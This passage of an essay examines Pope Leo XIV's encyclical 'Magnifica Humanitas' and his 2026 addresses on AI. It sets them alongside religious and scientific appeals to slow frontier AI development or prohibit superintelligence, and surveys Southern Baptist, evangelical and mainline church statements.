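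The Holy See's diplomats have asked for a moratorium on the development and use of these weapons while governments negotiate a binding treaty to replace it. This shows that the Vatican will ask for a halt explicitly when it wants one, which is relevant to interpreting Leo's vaguer statements about the rest of AI.

Diplomacy has achieved little so far. Members of the convention decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. The General Assembly can vote by majority, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, but the Holy See, as an observer, has no vote there. More than twelve years after Tomasi's speech, Leo XIV (2026) was still encouraging governments to take concrete steps towards a ban, this time the states due to meet in Geneva that November. He did so in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*,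 an address of 30 October to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life.

Leo deals with weapons in chapter five of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In the October address he cited paragraphs 198 to 200 for the rule that decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. An officer who approves a target from a computer's list every few seconds is formally in control but does not meet this standard, because he knows almost nothing about the people on the list. Leo also applied the rule outside war, saying that officials risk reducing a person to a piece of data when they put that person on a list of suspects or in a border-control database.

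### From the inherited warnings to systems that nobody fully understands

Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution in *Rerum Novarum*, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican published it ten days later with the subtitle "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence".

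In paragraphs 92 to 94, Leo takes up his predecessors' warnings about technical power. Here he mostly continues a tradition that, by itself, gives no reason to slow anything down.

In paragraph 98, Leo adds to the older warnings by describing AI systems as "cultivated" rather than built and pointing out how poorly people understand them. The description is fair, because nobody writes the rules that a finished model follows. Engineers choose a large model's general structure, the data it will learn from and a way of scoring its answers. An automatic process then repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the scores improve. Researchers who want to know why the model gave a particular answer have to investigate afterwards, with methods that still explain only part of what goes on inside. An engineer can calculate how much a bridge will carry before construction, whereas AI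 developers can estimate how capable a new model will be but often find out what it can do by testing it. Those tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

Francis's version of the precautionary principle, in section 186 of *Laudato Si’*, puts the burden of proof on a project's promoters once objective information points to grave harm. Developers who cannot explain how their own systems work would find it very hard to supply such proof. Together with paragraph 98, the principle could support a strong case for stopping the most dangerous kinds of training, but that case would need objective information that the systems could cause grave harm. A poor understanding of the systems is not enough, because people have safely used many things they did not understand, including aspirin for most of a century.

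Leo's own conclusion is more general. In paragraphs 97 and 104, as he summarised them in October, he argues that the future of AI depends on human choices, so people have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and, when necessary, refuse them. Refusing an application doesn't stop development of the underlying model. If a hospital declines to let software decide which patients to treat, for example, the developer can still go on training a better model.

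### Slower adoption, and a politics able to slow things down

Leo discusses pace most directly in paragraphs 106 and 107. In paragraph 106, he supports a slower pace "in adopting AI". As with refusing an application, this is mostly up to those who buy AI or decide where to allow it, such as school boards, hospital managers, employers and bishops. They need not wait for a treaty, and subsidiarity favours leaving such decisions with them. A diocese that wants to keep chatbots out of its schools for two years, while teachers find out how they affect children's reading, could fairly cite this paragraph.

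Slower adoption would affect development only indirectly. AI companies fund training with revenue from customers and with investment that depends on expected future revenue. If many institutions waited, the companies might have less to invest, or they might equally turn to other customers, including armies. Slower adoption would also do little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory before a product goes on sale. Paragraph 98 makes those dangers the most worrying, because if nobody fully understands what a developer is cultivating, the risk begins as soon as the developer starts cultivating it.

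Paragraph 107 deals more directly with AI research. In it, Leo calls for a politics able to slow things down, a capacity that a government could have and still decide not to use. A government with no inspectors, legal powers or agreement with its rivals could not slow AI even if every voter wanted it to. Two months after Leo published the encyclical, *Pacing the Frontier* asked for much the same capacity. It was more specific than the encyclical about the research involved, while Leo had a broader view of who should control that capacity.

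Leo's view of control depends on his argument about alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims and values that people intend. Many engineers regard alignment as the central safety problem and think AI will be safe to develop once they solve it. In paragraph 107, Leo argues that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values. Suppose a company's system does exactly what its managers want, and hundreds of millions of people consult it about their marriages, their children and how to vote. Nobody outside the company has had a say in how it answers. Solving alignment would then have worsened the problem that Francis described in *Laudato Si’*, of a small group gaining dominance over everyone else.

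Leo would therefore have reason to want a slower pace even if the technical dangers disappeared, because public debate about whose values a system should serve takes time however reliable the system is. Amodei's argument for pacing, by contrast, rests mainly on technical dangers, so progress in alignment would weaken it.

Governments are not neutral judges of when to slow AI. A state that gained the power to slow AI companies could use it to impose its own values on their systems, or to slow everyone except the firms that work for its army. A president who sees AI as a contest, as Trump does, has little reason to slow it down. Leo's answer is effective international institutions, which he called for in October, citing paragraph 64, and described as perhaps the most urgent need of all. Subsidiarity supports him here too, because if no single country can restrain a global race without falling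 behind, the lowest level able to do it well is an international one.

### Disarming AI

In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, Leo writes that AI must be "disarmed", by which he means freed from the race for military, commercial and geopolitical dominance. He had already wished the world a peace that was "unarmed and disarming" in his first greeting from the balcony of St Peter's. He used the phrase again in the title of his message for the 2026 World Day of Peace, in which he objected that leaders were delegating decisions about life and death to machines. In the encyclical he extends the idea to companies, whose competition for customers and investors is not violent but can be just as hard to leave.

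A race makes developers go faster than they would alone. A company may want to spend another three months on testing but fear that a rival will overtake it in that time. If the race ended or eased, development would probably slow down even without a speed limit. Paragraph 110 therefore bears on pace more than its wording suggests, particularly in frontier development, where competition is fiercest. It also makes Leo's position hard to reconcile with the view that the right side must win first and write the rules afterwards. In October he said that people who see AI's development merely as a race to be won risk looking only at the finishing line and forgetting those they leave behind.

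Disarmament between states has usually required them to act together and check on one another, as John XXIII asked in *Pacem in Terris*. The same is true of AI, because a laboratory that disarms alone may only lose its place to a less careful competitor. Checking is also harder, since governments can count missiles more easily than they can inspect what a company is training in a data centre. Leo did not need to solve this in an encyclical, but until someone does, nobody can achieve the goal of "disarming AI" by acting alone. His October speech is most definite about weapons. After quoting the word from paragraph 110, he asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, but he made no comparable request about commercial competition.

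In paragraph 111 of the encyclical, the pope appeals to developers, who can act sooner than legislators and sometimes know of dangers that nobody outside their company does. At least one frontier company was listening, since Anthropic took part in the encyclical's launch. But an engineer who resigns or refuses a task can expect to be replaced, so an appeal to conscience has the same weakness as one company disarming alone. It may work better when many developers respond together, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did, although they were acting on their own fears and not necessarily responding to the pope.

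### How the text compares with the headlines

In paragraph 106 of the encyclical, Pope Leo wants a slower pace of AI adoption. In paragraph 107, he writes about the ability of politics to slow things down. Some news reports combined the two and replaced adoption with development, telling readers that the pope had urged governments to slow the development of AI. That is a stronger demand than either paragraph contains.

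The encyclical leans towards slower AI development, but the wording of paragraphs 106 and 107 does not amount to a request for a limit on training. That distinction matters to a legislator deciding how to vote. The reports were still understandable, because Leo would hardly want politicians to acquire a power he thought they should never use, and his criticism of the race applies to companies that develop AI.

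Leo's support for slower adoption and for a politics with the power to slow things down falls even further short of the measures that campaigners have proposed. A pause needs a length and a way of deciding which systems it covers. A compute limit needs a figure for the most computing power a developer may use to train a model. To prohibit superintelligence, governments would have to define it and say what would justify lifting the ban. A timetable needs dates. Leo's position neither commits him to any of these measures nor rules them out. A Catholic may argue that one of them is the best way to apply his teaching, as long as he or she presents it as an argument and not as the pope's demand.

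Popes tend to leave such details to others, and a number set in 2026 could be outdated by 2028. But the Holy See has named a measure and a forum for autonomous weapons, so its lack of detail on frontier development probably also reflects uncertainty about what to ask for.

### Leo's remarks in the autumn of 2026

By September, industry leaders were themselves talking about pacing, and Leo had several opportunities to join in. On 24 September, twelve days after Amodei's essay, he spoke to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which advises the Vatican and chooses its members for their scientific work, regardless of religion. In *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, Leo XIV (2026) first said that the full impact of AI and related technologies remained uncertain, but that they might improve medicine, strengthen food and energy systems and deepen our understanding of the universe.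 He then said that people must recognise the risks because the promise is so great. He mentioned surveillance, manipulation and discrimination, and quoted the encyclical on the "enormous amounts of energy and water" that current AI systems require.

In the same speech he said that sophisticated cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons may create new dangers "when developed or deployed without adequate safeguards and human oversight". He included development, so he does not think caution can wait until a system is ready for release. He also tied the danger to missing safeguards, which suggests that work on at least the cyber capabilities could go ahead once the safeguards were adequate. He concluded, as Paul VI and John Paul II had, that responsibility must grow along with scientific and technological power.

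Leo was talking about climate change when he said in the same speech that "we cannot respond to these challenges only after disaster has already struck" and asked for a move from emergency response to prevention. The challenges he meant were droughts, floods and fires, but the line, quoted alone, is easy to mistake for an argument for restraining AI before a catastrophe. A few sentences later he widened the point, asking scientists to consider "from the outset" what their scientific and technological choices may do to humanity and to creation. That request can fairly apply to AI, though thinking about consequences early may or may not lead scientists to go more slowly.

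Four days later, at a press conference on his trip to France, Leo said he was not in a panic about AI but people should take the warnings seriously. His position had changed little since *Antiqua et Nova*, in which the Vatican's departments used almost the same terms about existential risk in 2025, but the people giving the warnings now included the heads of the leading AI companies. Taking a warning seriously means examining it and preparing for the possibility that it is true, without necessarily adopting the remedy recommended by the person giving it.

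Leo gave his fullest account of the subject on 30 October, to the meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life. He told the participants, who had come from many countries, that he thought they shared a certain unease about the development of AI. People recognise the direction they should take, he said, but they are not doing enough to move forward in it. He then offered five considerations:

- The future of AI is open, and people are responsible for guiding, changing and sometimes refusing its applications.
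- Machines are tools, not persons, and giving them rights or legal personality could obscure who is responsible when they do harm.
- People must never delegate certain decisions to machines, above all those about life, liberty and force.
- AI must serve the common good, with its benefits shared fairly, especially with those most in need.
- The world needs institutions that can put ethical principles into practice.

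None of the five is about pace. The first comes closest, because Leo added there that a reliable system that serves the human person is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Developers make this choice whenever they divide money and staff between making a model more capable and making it more dependable. If they followed Leo, they would accept a less powerful model in return for one they could control, and because AI companies mostly measure progress by capability, the result would look like a slowdown. Even so, Leo said only which kind of system is worth more, and did not tell anyone to stop building the other kind.

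The second consideration draws on paragraph 99 of the encyclical, where Leo writes that AI systems have no experience of life and do not know from within what love, work or responsibility mean. In October he applied this point to the protection of people harmed by AI. He argued that if the law treated an AI system as a person, its victims could face a faceless entity while the company that built and sold the system avoided blame.

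Leo's fourth consideration limits how freely anyone can recommend delay in his name. Quoting paragraph 161, he said that justice now also involves access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care, knowledge, tools and opportunities. If a slower pace kept a useful diagnostic tool from a clinic in a poor country, that would be a harm by Leo's own standards, and anyone defending the delay would have to show that it prevented something worse.

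Leo called the fifth challenge perhaps the most urgent. People already know many of the ethical principles that should govern AI, he said, but they lack institutions to apply them. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that others can examine and contest decisions about how AI is developed and used, and people harmed by AI can obtain remedies. This was a candid admission, since the Church he leads has issued many such principles, including those of the Rome Call. It also makes paragraph 107 more concrete, because a politics able to slow AI down would need standards, inspectors and someone with the authority to say no. The Holy See's diplomats had already proposed an international organisation for AI during the Geneva talks on weapons. The Vatican also has its own commission on AI, but no Vatican body can inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing,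 so governments would have to create the institutions Leo described.

### Where Leo stands among the five stances

Leo does not want to speed up AI development, and his criticism of the race puts him at odds with those who do. In paragraphs 106 and 107 he chose to address the pace of development, which he could easily have avoided, whereas most of the October address and much of what Francis said seem to concern only how AI is used. Leo has asked for a moratorium and a ban only on autonomous weapons, so neither a general pause nor a prohibition of superintelligence describes his position.

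Slowing down where safeguards lag is the stance that best fits Leo's statements taken together, though he has not stated the rule in those words. He favours slower adoption and a politics capable of slowing AI. In September he said that the danger of cyber capabilities and weapons lay in the lack of safeguards, and in October he ranked reliability above power and said that the necessary institutions were missing. Anyone who holds all these views has good reason to think that frontier development should go no faster than oversight can follow. Leo has come close to saying so about the adoption of AI. He has said less about the training of frontier models, and his position there is hard to distinguish from that of the July signatories, who want a working means of slowing development but have not said when to use it.

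Leo also means more by safeguards than the companies do. Amodei and Altman would let development proceed as safety techniques and outside checks improve. Leo would also want to know who chose the system's values, whether the poor will share in the benefits and whether someone harmed by the system can obtain a remedy. Read strictly, his condition is more demanding, because a laboratory might solve its technical problems years before the world had built the institutions needed to meet it. It is also harder to apply, because engineers can report that a model failed a safety test, but there is no agreed measure of whether public control of AI has caught up.

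Leo's statements also differ in authority. He discussed slower adoption and political capacity in an encyclical, but he was answering journalists when he said that people should take the warnings seriously, the remark that most directly addresses what industry leaders were saying in September. A Catholic employee of an AI company can therefore cite the encyclical if she tells a hospital to wait before installing the company's product, but she has to supply more of the argument herself if she tells the company to delay its next training run.

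## Religious support for prohibiting superintelligence

Leo XIV has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, but not on any other kind of AI. Some believers would also ban superintelligence until scientists agree that building it is safe and the public accepts it. They include prominent American evangelicals and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI. Most of their appeals came from work with secular scientists, especially with the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

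### Consent and pride

If a company believes its next project has a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone, it would seem to need everyone's permission, just as a surgeon would need a patient's permission for an operation with the same risk of death. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), its co-founder Anthony Aguirre complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK".

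Extinction differs from other risks that governments impose without people's consent, such as traffic and nuclear power, because afterward no one could vote out the government, withdraw a dangerous drug, or sue. Believers can go further and argue that if human life is a gift from God and not people's own property, people have no right to gamble all of it away, even by a unanimous vote. The duty Benedict XVI described, to protect mankind from self-destruction, would still apply if mankind had agreed to the gamble.

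Waiting also imposes risks on people who have not consented to them, such as patients whom a superintelligence might have cured. Supporters of a ban answer that narrower AI tools can provide most of the benefits. If that prediction is wrong, the argument from consent is much weaker.

The charge that building superintelligence is an act of pride draws on Genesis, where the serpent tempts Eve with the promise of being like God and the builders of Babel want a tower that reaches heaven. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, calls substituting "an artifact of human making" for God idolatry, and warns that AI may be more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or seem to. Perrigo quoted this passage in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* to explain why some Catholic theologians see human-level AI as a new false idol. In September 2025, Max Tegmark,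 the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Religion News Service that he hoped the pope would reject "some sort of strange digital God created by atheists from San Francisco" (*Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'*, 2025).

Idolatry depends on how people treat a thing, though, and a laboratory could build a machine cleverer than any human without anyone worshipping it. Benedict saw technology as a response to God's command to till and keep the earth, so a Catholic can't assume that making something powerful is an act of pride. The charge fits best where developers say they want to create humanity's successor. It also implies a permanent ban, because if building a superior being is wrong in itself, no safety research could make it right. But the appeals believers have signed would all let the work go ahead once it is safe and the public agrees, so they depend on the argument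 from consent.

### The letter to President Trump

On 21 May 2025, two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Moore leads the Congress of Christian Leaders and served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign. Rodriguez leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and spoke at Trump's first inauguration. Fox News counted 18 signatories at the time. The hosted copy now has more than 30, including Doug Clay, general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, and a man who signed as "Christian and father".

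Moore and Rodriguez wanted America to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases and solve practical problems". They opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They wrote that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, and did not ask for a slowdown. They wrote "We must win" about the AI race, but added that victory must not come at any cost.

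In their May 2025 letter, the evangelicals objected to uncontrollable AI but did not ask for a law against it. They mainly proposed an advisory council, or an existing agency with the same task, that would include people of faith and consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Trump could have appointed such a council without changing any laboratory's plans. The letter therefore isn't evidence that they wanted a ban at the time.

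### The appeal from Rome and the Statement on Superintelligence

The demand for a ban came in September, at the World Meeting on Human Fraternity in Rome. The Fratelli Tutti Foundation, a Vatican body named after Francis's 2020 encyclical on fraternity, co-organised the meeting with St Peter's Basilica. One of its 15 round tables, on AI, produced the appeal *Fraternity in the age of AI*. The appeal says nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence without "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "clear and broad public consent". It also calls for a binding treaty, an oversight institution with enforcement powers, and a right to live free of AI.

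The drafters addressed the appeal to Leo XIV, who did not issue it himself, so although it had a Vatican sponsor, it commits only the people who signed it. There were 18 drafters, according to *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (Benanti, Bengio, Belisario and colleagues, 2025), a lightly edited version of the text. Benanti was the scientific coordinator. Most of the others were computer scientists, entrepreneurs and writers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and the musician will.i.am. *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)*, published in a participant's newsletter, LeggeZero (2025), described the appeal as the joint work of "secular scientists, experts, entrepreneurs, activists, and lawyers", who argued over everything from commas to the meaning of "superintelligence".

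Less than six weeks later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when two conditions are met. The first repeats the Rome appeal's words about scientific consensus. The second is "strong public buy-in", which sounds like a lower bar than consent. Benanti, Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed both texts. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement, 5,000 of them through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

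Neither text specifies who would decide that the conditions hold. Scientists could reach a consensus without any official body to declare it, and "buy-in" might mean a referendum, a treaty or a favourable opinion poll. With the statement, the institute released a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A poll of one country cannot show that the rest of the world consents. Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures. That is a fair description of the first condition, which developers could meet by showing that their work is safe. But safety research alone cannot secure buy-in, the second condition, and the statement amounts to a ban until both are met.

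The best-known religious signatories are Benanti, Moore and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Moore repeated the main sentence of his letter to Trump almost word for word, and added that creating superintelligent machines was "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Kim was milder, warning against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" and against rushing to build machines that people cannot control. The press release introduced Benanti as "Papal AI Advisor", although the newsletter had described him a month earlier as a former adviser to Francis. Benanti's and Kim's signatures do not commit the Vatican or the National Association of Evangelicals.

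*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 repeats the call for a prohibition with both conditions, and its signatures show the same distinction. Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed it as an organisation, while Kim signed as an individual, as did a Catholic priest, Michael Baggot, and a rabbi, Geoff Mitelman.

### The Rome Declaration of July 2026

In July 2026, about 200 people, including more than two dozen Nobel laureates, met for three days to discuss AI and nuclear war. Their declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), does not mention superintelligence, but it calls on governments, companies and international organisations "to enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms such as verification and outside evaluations. Like Leo, who calls for politics able to slow things down, the participants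 ask for the means to slow AI. They set no date or threshold for using them.

The participants were firmer about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. They wrote that no organisation should start a fully automated version of this process, and no government should permit it, without the means to monitor the systems and halt them if needed. A company with these means could follow the rule and still build superintelligence. They also wanted developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable when the models depart from them.

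They wrote that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons, and called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Mares (2026), in *Nobel laureates call pope’s encyclical a ‘clarion call’*, described this as a treaty banning AI from launch systems, but the wording is narrower. An army could still use AI to analyse radar signals if a human made the launch decision and other governments did not consider this reckless. They also called on nuclear states to review how well their forces could resist interference by AI, and to negotiate the complete elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time.

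The Vatican hosted the assembly at Borgo Laudato Si', on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo (Religion Watch, *On/File*, 2026). At least five cardinals spoke there, including Fabio Baggio, who said that innovation often moves faster than reflection (Sunday Examiner, *Nobel Laureates convene at Castel Gandolfo to address AI and nuclear threats*, 2026). But the participants adopted the declaration in their own names, and the laureates signed it at Rome's city hall. Neither the declaration nor the reports of the signing indicate that the Holy See signed it. The declaration has no legal force, and Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network wrote that its practical value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules (quoted in Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026).

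### The scientists at the Vatican

Supporters of prohibition had their best opportunity to persuade the Vatican on 30 October 2026, when the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute held a joint meeting there. AI researchers and the Vatican's commission on AI attended, and the pope received some of them that morning.

Russell, who teaches computer science at Berkeley, said that the leading AI companies intend to build superhuman machines and admit that if they succeed "there's a good chance that every human being will die". Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reported his conclusion that people must turn away from this course and build systems "that are guaranteed to remain under control".

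This argument matters to a Catholic because Francis's version of the precautionary principle applies once objective information points to grave harm. A warning from the people building a system is some evidence of such harm, especially when it could drive away customers or invite regulation. But it is only an opinion, and developers disagree widely about how likely the harm is. Anyone who accepts the warning as sufficient evidence would have good grounds for halting the project. Russell's "guaranteed" is also close to Francis's demand for conclusive proof.

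Tegmark focused more on what the Church could do, saying that the Vatican could help steer AI onto a better path with strong moral leadership. He said heads of AI companies had predicted that "AI will be in charge, not humans". According to McLellan, Tegmark told a forum in the Vatican Gardens in October 2024 that the Church must advocate a pause in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people across many kinds of mental work. Vatican News reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also attended the 2026 meeting, but did not include his remarks. Valérie Pisano, who runs the Canadian research institute Mila, called for systems that are safer by design, and for laws and treaties.

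The researchers' assessments still differed when the day ended. Vatican News reported that they agreed on the need for verifiable guarantees and legal responsibility, and that the aim was not to stop innovation. Benanti, who chaired the morning session, said that people had agreed on principles for years and that the researchers now wanted binding rules, institutions able to check compliance, and a person answerable for every decision involving a machine. Leo did not endorse a prohibition in his address. The Vatican helped organise the event and heard supporters of prohibition, but it did not adopt their demand.

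### Whether campaigners are borrowing religious authority

The Future of Life Institute has worked with religious groups since at least 2024. Its project page, *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, justifies this work on the grounds that about 84 per cent of the world's people belong to a traditional religion, yet religious views are largely absent from strategic discussions of AI. The institute's staff have helped organise meetings of Christian and Muslim leaders in Abuja, African bishops in Nairobi and Hindu thinkers in Haridwar. They also supported a Latter-day Saint initiative that held a conference in Salt Lake City.

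The Future of Life Institute also planned to award up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000, according to its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*. It lists 16 winning projects. One will teach American pastors about the dangers of AI companions, and another will bring together Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa to write a declaration. Applicants had to propose "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI. The institute gave Moore and Rodriguez's letter and the Rome appeal as examples.

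Critics can fairly object that secular campaigners are borrowing religious authority. Tegmark helped to draft the Rome appeal, and Moore launched his letter at an event where Tegmark was a panellist. Perrigo reported that the institute's representatives then passed the letter to journalists. The institute could therefore show religious groups two examples of religious red lines that its own people had helped to write or publicise. Some of the language has also spread to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026), which has a passage on the wisdom of world religions nearly identical to one on the institute's project page.

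Other campaigners have used the pope's words to support demands he did not make. The day after the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*, PauseAI published *Let’s disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, quoting him on a politics capable of slowing things down. PauseAI then asked readers to sign the call for a prohibition and to write to their representatives demanding a pause. Readers could easily have concluded that he supported both.

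The institute can reply that it lets each group choose its own red lines and that grant recipients may not use the money for lobbying. Believers also had their own reasons for concern. The Vatican published its warning about idolatry four months before Moore's letter, and a campaign against the AI race is unlikely to have written Moore's insistence on winning it. Religious leaders need to learn about AI from someone, and AI companies are courting them too. The Arab Times (2026) reports that Anthropic has done so most assertively. Brian Boyd, the institute's liaison with American faith groups, said there was "some aspect of PR" in the companies' efforts.

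This is a good answer to the suspicion that the religious signatories are insincere or that the institute supplied their words. But the appeals aren't independent of one another. The same few people drafted or signed most of them, and the condition about scientific consensus passed from one to the next almost unchanged, so counting each appeal as a separate religious judgment exaggerates the support for a ban. If a church's own assembly debated the question and voted for prohibition, that would be stronger evidence of religious support.

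## Protestant, Orthodox and Latter-day Saint positions

In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution in New Orleans calling for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI. The resolution did not propose prohibiting any AI. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* described it as probably the first statement on the ethics of AI from a major denominational body. Other Protestant, Orthodox and Latter-day Saint leaders have also spoken about AI, but mostly about how people should design and use it and much less about how fast companies should build it.

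### Southern Baptists

The convention's policy office, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), had already published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in April 2019. More than 70 leaders signed its 12 articles, which cover subjects from privacy to public policy. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* quoted the statement's advice that Christians "must not fear the future". Some readers found the statement's theology too narrow. The ERLC replied that the narrowness was deliberate, since the drafters had never claimed to speak for all evangelicals.

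The signatories expected AI to surpass many human abilities, but saw a theological reason to stay calm, because they believed that nothing people create can thwart God's plan or replace human beings as the bearers of his image. The article gives Christians a reason not to despair, but it doesn't guarantee that AI will never destroy humanity. Christians have trusted in God's plan through plagues and wars that killed a large part of the population, and the promise did not protect those who died. The article is also little help in judging how dangerous a particular machine is.

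The evangelicals who signed in 2019 differed most from the Holy See on weapons. They accepted AI in warfare under just war principles, thought it might spare civilians, and required human oversight of lethal action. A signatory could therefore support a system that the Holy See's proposed ban would outlaw, depending on how much oversight he thought sufficient.

The 2023 resolution has more authority than the 2019 statement because an assembly voted for it. *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023), a Christian Post column by a former head of the ERLC, explains that such resolutions are not binding but show where the consensus lies at a given time. They can also direct the work of the denomination's lobbyists, and the ERLC said this one would be the basis of its advocacy on AI. Kristen Ferguson, vice chair of the committee that presented it, told Baptist Press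 (2023) that the committee acted because use of the technologies was growing.

The messengers, as Baptists call their delegates, did not ask for slower development, though "utmost care" might suggest it. A laboratory could sincerely claim to be taking the utmost care at its present speed. The messengers did want Christians to shape the technology early instead of reacting once it had changed their churches, but this is advice about when Christians should get involved. The resolution fits the stance of guiding how AI is used without addressing how fast it is developed.

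Later Southern Baptist statements have concentrated on church life. In June 2026 a group of the convention's leaders issued Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which tells ministers to oppose deception and guard their people's privacy when they use AI. Like Francis, the leaders deny that technology is morally neutral. They were responding to a survey of Protestant churchgoers in which 28 per cent said AI's influence on Christianity did not concern them and 11 per cent were unsure, leaving about six in ten concerned, according to Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings* (2026). The messengers who met that month adopted 11 resolutions, according to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). One affirmed the importance of in-person church "amid the growth of technology" (Baptist Messenger,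 2026).

State conventions also pass their own resolutions, and Alabama's Baptists adopted one on AI in November 2026 (The Alabama Baptist, *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions*, 2026). In *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, Yaffee (2026) summarised the state mission board's message as a reminder that AI is a tool and does not supersede faith in God or the Bible. That message is compatible with any view on how fast AI should be developed.

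### The National Association of Evangelicals

The National Association of Evangelicals represents about 40 denominations, but not the Southern Baptists, who have never joined. It issued a policy statement on AI in autumn 2026. Mint mentioned the statement but did not report any of its demands, so the coverage doesn't show where the association stands on the pace of AI development.

The National Association of Evangelicals' earlier requests are easier to assess. In June 2025 it urged congressional leaders to reject a proposed ten-year block on state and local regulation of AI. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Newspapers confusingly called the proposal a moratorium, though it would have halted regulation of AI rather than AI itself. The association also joined other religious groups in asking lawmakers to ensure that chatbots do not reinforce "self-harm, addictive or exploitative patterns".

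The association's stated reason for keeping state regulation possible was that states should be free to write responsive and innovative policies. States could use that freedom to slow AI, somewhat as Leo XIV wants politics to be able to slow things down, but they could also use it to protect children from chatbots without delaying any training runs.

Walter Kim, the association's president, has gone further than the association. In the National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Unite Behind Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), he said that AI's rapid advance "is outstripping our ethical considerations". He asked there for principled frameworks but, like Paul VI and John Paul II, who had made similar complaints, did not conclude that technology should slow down. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) wrote that "we must shape AI before it shapes us", which implies a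 deadline but not a limit on the pace of development. He also signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a conditional ban.

### Mainline churches and church councils

The older, generally more liberal American denominations are still working out their positions on AI. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held its AI summit in August 2026, but only its General Assembly, which meets every two years, can adopt a position for the denomination. The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America has published a paper on the theological foundations for thinking about AI. The paper is meant to widen discussion, according to Potter (2026) in *ELCA releases paper on artificial intelligence considerations*. A social statement, the church's most authoritative form of teaching on public questions, would require a two-thirds vote of its national assembly.

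The National Council of Churches, which brings together 37 American denominations with about 30 million members, had no agreed position on AI in October 2026, when the public argument was at its height. Its board met in Philadelphia that month, a few weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for pacing AI development, and adopted statements on religious freedom, a planned livestreamed execution, Cuba and voting rights. The meeting also included a breakfast round table on AI, and Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026) reported plans for a fuller meeting in early 2027 to work on "guidance and guardrails".

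The General Synod could commit the whole Church of England to a position on AI, because it brings together bishops, clergy and laity and can make church law. But the best-known Anglican contributions on AI have come from individual bishops. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which does not address speed, in April 2024. Other bishops have worked through Parliament, where 26 of them sit in the House of Lords. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, served on the Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018. The Bishop of Coventry served on a later committee, which published a report on AI in weapons, titled *Proceed with Caution*, in 2023. These reports are Parliament's work, not church teaching, although bishops helped to write them.

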